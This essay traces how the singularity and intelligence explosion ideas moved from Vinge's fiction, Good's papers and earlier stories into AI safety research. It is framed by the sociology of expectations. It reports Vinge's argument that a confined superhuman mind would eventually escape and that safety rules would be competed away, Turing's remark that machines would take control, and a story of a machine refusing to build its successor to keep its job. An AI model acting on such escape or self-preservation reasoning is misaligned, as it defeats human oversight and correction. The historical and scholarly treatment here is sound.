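# How speculative fictions turned into research agendas in AI safety

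## How claims about the future shape research in the present

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of it began with worries about superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Two other ideas usually appear with it. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines or minds smarter than humans change the world so much that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. The intelligence explosion is a supposed runaway process in which machines good at designing machines build ever better ones, faster and faster. Writers often conflate the two, but the explosion is a process that might or might not produce the limit on foresight that defines the singularity.

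Both ideas passed through science fiction, and an early account of the singularity was partly about the difficulty of writing it. *Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, described how writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to respect known science, met "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated carefully from the technology around them. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Vinge's later revision added that writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible, or for keeping such machines at a safe distance from the plot.

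By 2026 AI companies were trying to measure part of a predicted process called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, whether or not the loop ever runs away. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the term more strictly as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The company has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI developers track how much of their research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's own AI research and development work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could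 soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already described recursive self-improvement in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

These numbers measure how a laboratory divides its work between people and machines, not a singularity. Even so, a problem that novelists faced in their work has become, over three decades, something that a company counts and publishes, though much was lost and added along the way. The puzzle is how people came to organise research around an event that none of them could observe.

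### From promise to requirement

Sociologists have studied similar shifts from speculation to research in other technologies. The sociology of expectations examines how claims about a technology's future affect work on it now. It is part of science and technology studies, which examines how researchers work and how technologies and societies shape one another. In this literature, an expectation is a public statement about a technology's future that other people can act on. Private hunches are excluded because other people can't fund or dispute them.

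*Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) connects the interest in claims about the future with a change in research policy. In the last decades of the twentieth century, governments and firms came to treat science as something to plan and manage for the sake of growth, so they had to decide how to respond to many competing promises. Borup and Konrad write that expectations also guide what researchers measure in the laboratory and how they build their models.

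The field's central idea comes from Harro van Lente's thesis *Promising technology* (1993), whose main claim is that promises turn into requirements. Van Lente looked for this change at three scales: one research project at the Dutch company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. He returned to the membrane case with Arie Rip in a 1998 article, *The Rise of Membrane Technology*.

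In engineering, a membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back, such as those used in plants that desalt seawater. Promoters of membranes held out the prospect of a future technology built on such barriers. Van Lente analyses how a "social world" emerged around this promise, made up of people and organisations who came to share an activity because they shared an expectation. These specialists gathered around a technology that did not yet exist in the form they described, whereas one would expect the technology to come first.

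Borup and Konrad describe in general terms how claims about the future can shape research through a promise-requirement cycle. Somebody offers a vague picture of a possible world. Others accept it and ask what the technology would have to do for the picture to come true. They identify specific functions, which define a "protected space", in practice a budget and a project. Work in that space produces further promises and requirements, and the cycle repeats. When someone buys a consumer product, the order is reversed. The customer starts with a requirement, the seller promises to meet it, and the customer usually gets something close to what the seller promised.

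A claim that researchers make freely about what a technology could do can become an obligation once others take it up, even if nobody ordered the work at the outset. Suppose some chemists tell a ministry that membranes could separate a certain mixture cheaply. The ministry likes the idea and asks how selective the membrane must be, how long it must last and how much it can cost. The chemists supply figures, which become the targets of a research programme. They then have to show that membranes can do what they said, and a chemist who would prefer to work on something else has to explain why.

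The same conversion can protect a project as well as burden it. Van Lente found that expectations at Akzo shaped the research agenda and also protected the project. This makes sense because, while a promise is still accepted, a manager who wants to cancel the work must argue against the promised future as well as this year's results.

A promise has these effects only if people accept it, and most promises compete with others. According to Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, a successful promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. Legitimacy is a reason for people to give up some of their options and commit to an uncertain course. Promoters usually find it in an urgent problem, or in the fear that a country that enters a race late will find no place left. Credibility depends above all on support from a core of specialists, though sponsors, firms and the public must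 also find the promise believable. Promoters can strengthen a promise's credibility by presenting progress as a law of nature. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, describes what engineers and firms have done, but people who cite it as a law suggest that the future it describes is inevitable.

Joly's main example is genetically modified crops. In the 1980s their promoters offered them as an answer to world hunger, and molecular biologists, who needed to discredit the alternatives, presented conventional plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left. Options that nobody supports early on tend to be abandoned, because a technology improves as people use it and build around it. Joly holds that research on transgenic plants locked out agro-ecological methods in this way, even though those methods might have had wide social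 and environmental benefits. If that is right, one effect of accepting a promise is that other work never gets done, which is much harder to document than a failed project.

Most of this literature concerns hopes, whereas AI safety began with a fear. Borup and Konrad observe that positive expectations outnumber negative ones in most fields. But the theory can also explain the effects of fears. Joly opens with climate change, where the picture of an irreversible and unacceptable future shapes what people do now because they believe they must act to avoid it. People who warn of a danger and call for research on it also imply that the research would reduce the danger. Once they have persuaded others that the problem is real and tractable, they may be obliged to make progress on it, as the chemists were with their membrane.

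### Looking at the future instead of into it

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied how people use their memories of the promises that earlier enthusiasts made. They proposed that scholars shift from looking into the future, or asking what a technology will do and when, to looking at it. Looking at the future means asking who is making a forecast, for which audience, and what the forecast does for them today, whether it brings in money, keeps a group of collaborators together or makes uncertainty easier to manage.

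Their case was xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissues and organs into humans. They combined published material going back at least two decades with focus groups and interviews of people in research, policy and surgery. The idea of using animal organs had fallen into disrepute, but genetic engineering revived it around 1990. If scientists could give pig tissue some attributes of the human immune system, a patient's body might tolerate it. One of the main British companies in the field predicted clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator recalled that whole organs had seemed "just round the corner" once researchers dealt with hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ. Researchers made progress against hyperacute rejection but then met further immune barriers.

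One detail from the regulator's interview fits van Lente's theory well, although Brown and Michael use it for another purpose. The regulatory body included a transplant surgeon because everybody had expected whole organs to be transplanted. It had no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although transplanting animal cells to treat the nervous system was another possible use. The membership still reflected the original expectation after that expectation had weakened.

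By the time of the interviews, nearly everyone told the same story about xenotransplantation, one of early promise and later disappointment. Brown and Michael call remembering the futures that people used to expect "retrospecting prospects". They were more interested in "prospecting retrospects", in which people use those memories to argue about what to expect now. Their respondents disagreed about the newest hope in medicine, embryonic stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation did not expect stem cells to meet obstacles on the same scale, because growing human cells did not go against basic biology the way putting a pig's kidney into a human being did. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh thought that stem cells would meet the same obstacles, and blamed the pressure to raise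 money, which encourages hype in any new field.

The surgeon and the researcher drew opposite forecasts from the same memory because they explained the disappointment differently. The surgeon blamed nature, which differs from case to case, while the researcher blamed the way science raises funds, which had not changed.

Brown and Michael explained the split using the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The trough describes how uncertainty varies with people's distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty is high among those who do the experiments, because they see how much can go wrong. It drops among those who use the results without having produced them, then rises again among outsiders who support a rival technology or object on moral grounds. The interviews fitted this shape fairly well. People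 doing primary research on biotechnology tended to doubt both stem cells and xenotransplantation, while those further away, especially potential users, could dismiss xenotransplantation and still believe in stem cells.

Two things complicate the idea that insiders know better. First, scientists who raise money sound as confident as users when they address investors, but as doubtful as other insiders when they return to the lab. Brown and Michael do not think this is necessarily a contradiction, since one person can fill both roles, but they do see a problem of accountability. Promoters can profit from a rising share price long before anyone can check the promise, and investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the loss if it fails. Second, confidence changes over time. As the difficulties of xenotransplantation became known, fewer people remained confident. The kidney patients' associations,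 which had once pushed hard for animal organs, lowered their hopes when they learned of these difficulties.

The evidence for these claims is thin, as Brown and Michael more or less concede when they call it a small snapshot of fieldwork. The surgeon is an awkward fit because he is close to the work on xenotransplantation and distant only from stem cells, so distance has to be measured separately for each technology. Brown and Michael also note that people tend to revise their former expectations to match what happened, yet their account of the early 1990s rests partly on what people said about it ten years later. One prominent researcher claimed never to have understood the optimism of colleagues, which may be accurate or may be hindsight. The interviews were also all done around the turn of the century. The Roslin researcher allowed that xenotransplantation might come back in a "phase two",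 and the study doesn't rule that out.

They also found their respondents' story circular. If people judge a technology to be young because hopes for it are high, and then attribute those hopes to its youth, the story of optimism followed by disappointment explains very little. The same objection applies to the hype cycle, the claimed pattern of rising expectations, disappointment and slow recovery.

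### Performative claims and their limits

A statement is performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. Joly uses the sociologist Robert Merton's classic example, in which a rumour that a bank is about to collapse leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals cause the collapse. Names can work in a similar way. Joly writes that "biotechnology" and "nanotechnology" began as buzzwords to attract resources, and a field comes to exist partly because people have a word for it. Borup and Konrad add that the word "nanotechnology" brought together existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry and to some extent aligned it, though some of the scientists found the label as limiting as it was useful.

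Nanotechnology reached the public already surrounded by fantasy. Selin (2006) describes a field filled from the start with futuristic promises and threats, including "grey goo", the fear of tiny machines that multiply out of control. In Selin's view, most accounts of nanotechnology had a touch of science fiction about them. AI researchers are therefore not the first who have had to work among such expectations.

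Brown and Michael use "performative" more broadly than Merton's example suggests. For them, the Roslin researcher's doubts about stem cells also influenced the contest, since a respected sceptic makes it harder for promoters to find allies, just as the surgeon's confidence made it easier. In their sense, a claim can be performative by changing what people do, whether or not it comes true as a result. It seems better to distinguish the two effects, because a forecast of disaster can frighten people into taking precautions that, if they work, make the forecast false.

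There are firm limits on what a forecast can bring about. Merton's bank is a special case, because a bank's survival depends directly on what its depositors believe. Enthusiasm for pig-kidney transplants can raise money for the surgeons and the pigs, but it has no influence over the immune system. Brown and Michael write that promises meet resistance from materials as well as from unimpressed publics, and that "the past is littered with failed futures". Borup and Konrad likewise concede that repeated rounds of the promise-requirement cycle may narrow the gap between promise and achievement, but do not always do so.

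A promise can even obstruct its own fulfilment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, describes firms that hesitated to invest because the promise was so vague that they couldn't tell what customers would eventually want. Each firm waited for another to move first, held back by the same vagueness that made the promise persuasive to policymakers. *The role of overpromising in system change* covers a different kind of case, comparing two waves of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, one in the 1970s and one around 2000. Both visions suited the mood of their time, and people committed themselves to overly optimistic expectations. Disillusionment follows when such expectations go unmet, but the first wave evidently did not prevent the second.

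A belief in recursive self-improvement can be partly self-fulfilling. A company that holds it can buy more computing power and hand more of its research to its models, which helps bring recursive self-improvement about. But the company's belief can't determine whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

### Origin, influence and truth

An idea such as the intelligence explosion raises three separate questions: where it came from, what it caused, and whether it is true. Each requires a different kind of evidence.

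Historians trace the origin of an idea through texts, dates and evidence of who read whom. Influence is harder to establish. If an idea appears in a novel and, years later, in a company's policy, one has to show that somebody carried it from one to the other. One also has to consider whether engineers would have reached the same concern unaided, since a person could realize without reading fiction that a machine able to design machines might improve itself. The methods of van Lente and of Brown and Michael suit this second inquiry. They do not suit the third and were never meant to, because scholars who use them deliberately set aside the question of what the future will contain.

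The origin and influence of an idea don't settle whether it is correct. Tracing the singularity to science fiction doesn't refute it, because a storyteller may describe something that later happens. The opposite mistake, perhaps more tempting at present, is to treat an idea's influence as a sign that it is correct. Companies now employ people to measure recursive self-improvement, which shows only that the idea has had influence. Hydrogen also had ministries and budgets devoted to it, and that support was not evidence that the predictions about it were correct.

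Evidence about whether claims about AI's future are true has to come from AI systems and the pace of AI research. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is the right kind of evidence, though outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in more than one way. A doubling in one year is large by the standards of most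 industries, but an intelligence explosion would also require the gains in speed to produce larger gains, and a comparison between two years cannot show whether they do.

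## Where the singularity and the intelligence explosion came from

The publication record offers less support than one might expect for the idea that the singularity and the intelligence explosion began as plot devices. Vinge explained the singularity partly through the troubles of novelists, which can make it look like one, and the intelligence explosion can raise the same suspicion. The two ideas had largely separate histories before Vinge joined them in 1993.

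### The story that Campbell rejected

The first story Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. According to Wikipedia, its hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee with human-level intelligence whose brain has a wireless link as part of an experiment. Vinge called this theme intelligence amplification, which means using technology to strengthen a natural mind instead of building an artificial one. A human author can write the thoughts of a chimpanzee with human intelligence, but the obvious sequel, about the first human to receive the same treatment, would need thoughts that no human author has.

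Vinge never wrote that sequel. In his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he had once tried something similar and that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, had turned it down. Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Campbell was making a point about all authors, since a character's ideas have to come from whoever is writing the book. An author can spend months on a puzzle and let the character solve it in seconds, as the novelist Larry Niven has observed, or can set only puzzles that the character is able to solve. These tricks produce a character who thinks faster than the author or has better luck, but they can't produce insights beyond the author's reach, which a story about a superhuman mind would seem to need.

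Vinge's practical lesson from the letter was to keep superhuman characters offstage or show them only as children or in disguise. He had seen both approaches used, the second by Campbell, and he got the idea that a superhuman could also be senile from a television comedy. He also came to think that writers face a broader problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than their own. He had started from "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found that he could not follow it to the end.

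This account dates from about twenty years after the story, when readers already associated Vinge with the singularity, and he may have remembered the sequence as neater than it was. But the order of events is fairly secure, because Campbell died in 1971, more than a decade before Vinge, by his own account, first used the word "singularity" in this sense. Vinge also told Jayme Lynn Blaschke, in a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that he had mentioned some of the radical consequences of such minds at the end of "Bookworm, Run!", a claim that anyone can check against the 1966 text.

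### Novels that avoid the singularity

The difficulty got in the way of most of what Vinge wanted to write. He told Blaschke that he liked both hard science fiction and stories on the grand scale of Olaf Stapledon, whose novels cover the history of the cosmos. The two were hard to combine, because interstellar empires now seemed likely to come after the human era, and neither Vinge nor his audience was "post-human". A story could avoid the problem by including a disaster large enough to send civilisation back to a lower level of technology, but his best-known novels use stranger methods.

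*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) depends on a stasis field, an invented technology that encloses people in a region where no time passes. Characters from the near future use it to reach the far future, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, they find a murder mystery on an Earth that an evolving humanity abandoned long before. Because they were in stasis when everyone else disappeared, Vinge can skip the singularity itself and still have a small group of ordinary people to carry the plot. In this novel the singularity does serve the plot, since it empties the planet and supplies a second mystery. But Vinge separated the plot from his forecast, writing in an afterword that the real event was very unlikely to be "a clean vanishing of the human race".

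In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) he altered the laws of physics instead. According to SF Encyclopedia, the novel's galaxy has four concentric zones. No intelligence can exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, which allows only limited AI and generally keeps travellers below the speed of light. In the Beyond, ships can go faster than light and AIs can be superhuman. At its far edge the Beyond merges into the Transcend, where minds become almost godlike. The villain is a superhuman AI that wakes after five billion years and absorbs civilisations by the million, but the zones leave room for humans and other limited creatures to matter. Vinge called the zones a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress", because he could set how much intelligence a scene contained by choosing its place in the galaxy.

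The zones and the stasis field are narrative devices that protect the story from the singularity, which was mostly an obstacle to the kind of fiction Vinge wanted to write. The dates support this reading, since he had publicly presented the singularity as a forecast before he published either novel.

### From a conference panel to a list of projects

Vinge told Blaschke that he first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at a scientific conference, the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He followed this with a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction. Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists no earlier printed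 use in this sense.

In the column's key passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole, because nobody living beforehand could see into it. The comparison is about what outsiders can know, not how quickly the machines would improve. He believed the singularity already haunted a number of science fiction writers. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, "needs a nuclear war in between", with enough recovery afterwards for the world to make sense. Vinge treated this plot device as evidence that careful people could not see past a certain point.

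Vinge made a fuller case in an essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The passage about the "opaque wall" is one paragraph of the essay, and the rest of the argument hardly depends on fiction. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He argued that once greater minds drove progress, they would speed it up, and that progress would include creating still greater minds in less time.

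Vinge compared this break with the arrival of humans to show why it would be so large. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die. People can run the test in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans had left other animals. He also did not think governments could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first.

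He then considered whether people could keep such a mind locked up. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Years of a prisoner's thinking would pass in a few minutes outside, and the prisoner would surely find a way to escape eventually. He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, he thought, and competition would favour versions without them.

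Vinge's experience of writing fiction shows most clearly in his next distinction, between "weakly superhuman" and "strongly superhuman" minds. A weakly superhuman mind is merely fast, while a strongly superhuman one would differ in kind, though he found it hard to say how. He suggested that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. Fiction has a similar distinction, since a novelist can write a character who solves the author's puzzle in seconds, but nobody can write the character in Campbell's letter. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

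The failure of novelists bears on whether people can foresee what superhuman minds would do, but not on whether such minds will exist, which Vinge argued from hardware and competition. Even on foresight, the evidence is weaker than the image of a wall implies, because a novelist needs the character's actual words and plans, whereas a forecaster may need much less. For example, someone who can't guess a strong chess program's next move can still predict that it will win.

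Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most of their colleagues believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

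The essay also contains a small research agenda. Vinge asked in his abstract whether people could guide events if they could not avoid them, and he hoped that intelligence amplification might offer a safer path than AI. He listed projects that this hope made more important and that ordinary computer science departments could start at once. Departments could enter teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, and build displays that let human intuition steer a machine's search through a complicated problem. They could also design decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving it, and interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a computer. He included the internet too, whose power he thought people vastly underestimated.

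Vinge's other proposals went beyond computer science. A direct link to the brain would help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. Tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a web of electrodes with extreme precision. Vinge also suggested giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains developed.

These proposals were a first step from promise to requirement, in van Lente's terms, but nobody had yet accepted the promise. The list came with no budget and committed no one, and several items, such as portable computing, had commercial backers who did not need the singularity as a reason to pursue them. It was also a poor safety agenda, as Vinge more or less admitted. He found some of his suggestions a little scary, worried that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create a sinister elite, and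 claimed only that the proposals might give people more options.

### What von Neumann said

While preparing the 1993 essay, Vinge looked for precursors and found an earlier use of the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In this obituary of his friend, a founder of modern computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. This acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

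The sentence is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, he warned that he had written it in haste, though he expected to have time for changes. The exact wording may therefore be unreliable. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to analytic continuation, a method for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. That method fails at a singularity, so the two men may have been making a mathematical joke about the limits of extrapolation.

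Von Neumann's remark is about technology in general and does not mention machines that think. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge agreed that both men expected an unknowable future, but said that for him the fundamental cause was the creation of something smarter than humans. Von Neumann therefore used the word before Vinge, with part of the same meaning, and did not arrive at it by trying to solve a problem with a plot.

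Vinge reached the idea of the singularity through fiction, but he did not invent it for a plot. He came across it as the reason why a story he wanted to write would not work. When Blaschke asked whether the concept owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge could not say which had influenced it more. He also thought that the idea "arises very naturally", and that people who think about technical progress mostly run into it independently.

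### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. Good presented an early version of the idea in a lecture for IBM at Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart. Good was somewhat sceptical of the project and reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

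Good's definition of learning in the lecture already has the form of a loop. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in ways that tend to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, of "type II", which the organisation can also learn to improve, and so on. Good used the definition to speculate about the layers of the brain and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion. Still, the definition suggests that he came to self-improvement by defining terms and asking ordinary questions about learning.

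Near the end of the lecture, Good described the explosion. Once a machine was good enough, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and he wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

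Good thought the world would probably pass quickly, with very little warning, from having no very good machine to having a great many, because no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". In nuclear physics, the critical size is the amount of material above which a chain reaction sustains itself. Good did not spell out the comparison, but the term clearly suggests it. He argued that simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He thus set a research priority out of concern for safety thirty-five years before Vinge's list.

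The famous version took several more years to appear. Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft that April and amended it in May 1964, and the paper came out in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*. It opens on a hopeful note. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, states that the survival of humanity depends on the early construction of such a machine. The argument then runs as follows:

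1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The third step follows almost directly from the definition, but the fourth assumes that improvements keep coming and do not become too hard to make.

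Good used the intelligence explosion to answer a practical objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a human, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that this showed highly intelligent people could overlook the explosion. He agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

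Good then tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. One published estimate put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. He noted that "the sign is uncertain", because such machines might also make the human race redundant. Good treated the arrival of a superhuman mind as a reason to fund the work, whereas in the story-writer's version it ends the usable future. Most of the rest of his paper covers memory, meaning and neural networks, which he thought a designer would need to understand.

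Good knew the science fiction on this subject. He wrote that it was curious how seldom people made the point about the explosion outside that literature, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He then discussed a story, without giving its author or title, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. In responding to the story, he introduced a single machine that upgrades itself, which is closer to today's usual picture of recursive self-improvement than the numbered steps above, where one machine designs another.

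Good also influenced fiction. The director Stanley Kubrick consulted him, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, and Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) gave the public its best-known picture of a dangerous thinking machine.

### Earlier versions

Good's remark about science fiction implies that storytellers had the idea first, and some had. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", which suggested that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. He developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants have destroyed their machines for fear that this would happen. In Butler's version, people breed the machines by choosing and improving those that serve them best, and the machines overtake their makers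 without designing their own successors.

Campbell supplied the missing step long before he became Vinge's editor. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines at war with alien invaders design a successor better than themselves. In "The Machine", which he published in 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, the people of another planet build thinking machines and set one of them the task of making a better one. It advances slowly at first, then faster and faster as it improves itself. This is almost exactly the intelligence explosion that Good described thirty years later, though Campbell did not use the name. The loop is a narrative device that briefly explains the origin of an all-powerful machine, and the story is about the people who depend on it.

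Turing's contribution is better documented. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his warning in a 1951 talk that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He thought the human species should feel greatly humbled even if people could keep the machine in its place by turning off the power at strategic moments. In another talk that year, included in a timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing said that machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. He ended that sentence with a reference to *Erewhon*, which is firm evidence that the idea of machines taking control passed from a novel to a scientist. Turing expected machines to improve by learning, but he did not extend the idea of designing machines to designing better designers of machines.

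By the 1960s the fear of machines that turn on their makers was widespread. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, connected computers with Frankenstein's monster, the sorcerer's apprentice and the androids of the science fiction magazines. Good made the narrower complaint that people outside fiction seldom noticed what would follow if machines could design machines.

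Good may have got that step from a story, from conversations with Turing, or from his own reasoning, and his citations do not show which. For the intelligence explosion, he cited three of his own earlier pieces: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, the IBM lecture, and an essay on the social implications of AI. The review dates from the same year as Turing's talks. Nothing in these citations connects Good with Campbell, although he clearly read some science fiction and may have forgotten where he first came across the idea. Others could reach the idea too. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would begin a rapid evolutionary process.

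The intelligence explosion therefore has a weaker claim to a fictional origin than the singularity does, even though it appeared in stories earlier. Campbell used it as a convenience, but later researchers took up Good's version, which he presented as an inference from a definition, in a paper about how to build an ultraintelligent machine and whether it would be worth the money.

Vinge's 1993 essay combined his own ideas with Good's. Vinge had been thinking about superhuman minds since the 1960s, and he later spoke of having "discovered" Good's paper, which suggests that he had not started from it. He quoted at length Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his description of the intelligence explosion. He credited Good with "the essence of the runaway" but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's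 tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. His complaint is reasonable for the 1965 paper, the only work of Good's that he cited, but Good had raised the possibility of extermination in his lecture at IBM.

Vinge saw no sharp line between fiction and technical work as sources. His essay's list of further sources includes Asimov, Niven and several of his own stories alongside technical papers on neurons. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) lists Good's paper next to *The End of Man?*, a work of fiction by the physicist Hannes Alfvén, under the question of what would happen if AI research succeeded. Readers who came to the subject through Vinge met Good's intelligence explosion and the novelist's opaque wall as parts of a single forecast.

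## How a circle of readers became a research field

Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone to build an organisation around the idea of the singularity, which he had come across in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*. In September 1998, aged 18, he described reading it to the mailing list of the Extropians, who were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. On page 47 he had read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled thinking first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

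The sentence comes from the note in which Vinge described Campbell's rejection letter, so Yudkowsky took the idea from a novelist's remarks about a story that nobody could write. Until then he had wanted to live as an uploaded mind in his favourite science fiction and fantasy worlds, but the singularity spoiled that daydream for him, as it had spoiled one for Vinge.

A few months after finding the book, Yudkowsky published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to the list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996) as an attempt to "drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. People who cannot understand what lies ahead have no obvious reason to hurry towards it, but Yudkowsky assumed that smarter minds would be ethical. He called them "Powers", Vinge's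 name for the godlike minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

By 1998 he still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer thought their ethics would protect people, because efficiency alone might require taking humans apart for their atoms. He was willing to accept that, and wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the odds of the various outcomes moved between 0% and 90%.

Some people who discussed Vinge's idea were less committed to it. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection on the economist Robin Hanson's website, one contributor objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly and failures of power or support would interrupt the runaway process.

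### A plan and an institute

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) turned the slogan into a project. He wrote that the future he sketched was "not intended as speculation" and that he meant to spend his life making it real. The plan centred on a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence gained each time to make the next redesign. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he thought that nanotechnology was the most likely technology to wipe out humanity and that a superhuman AI had to arrive first as a safeguard.

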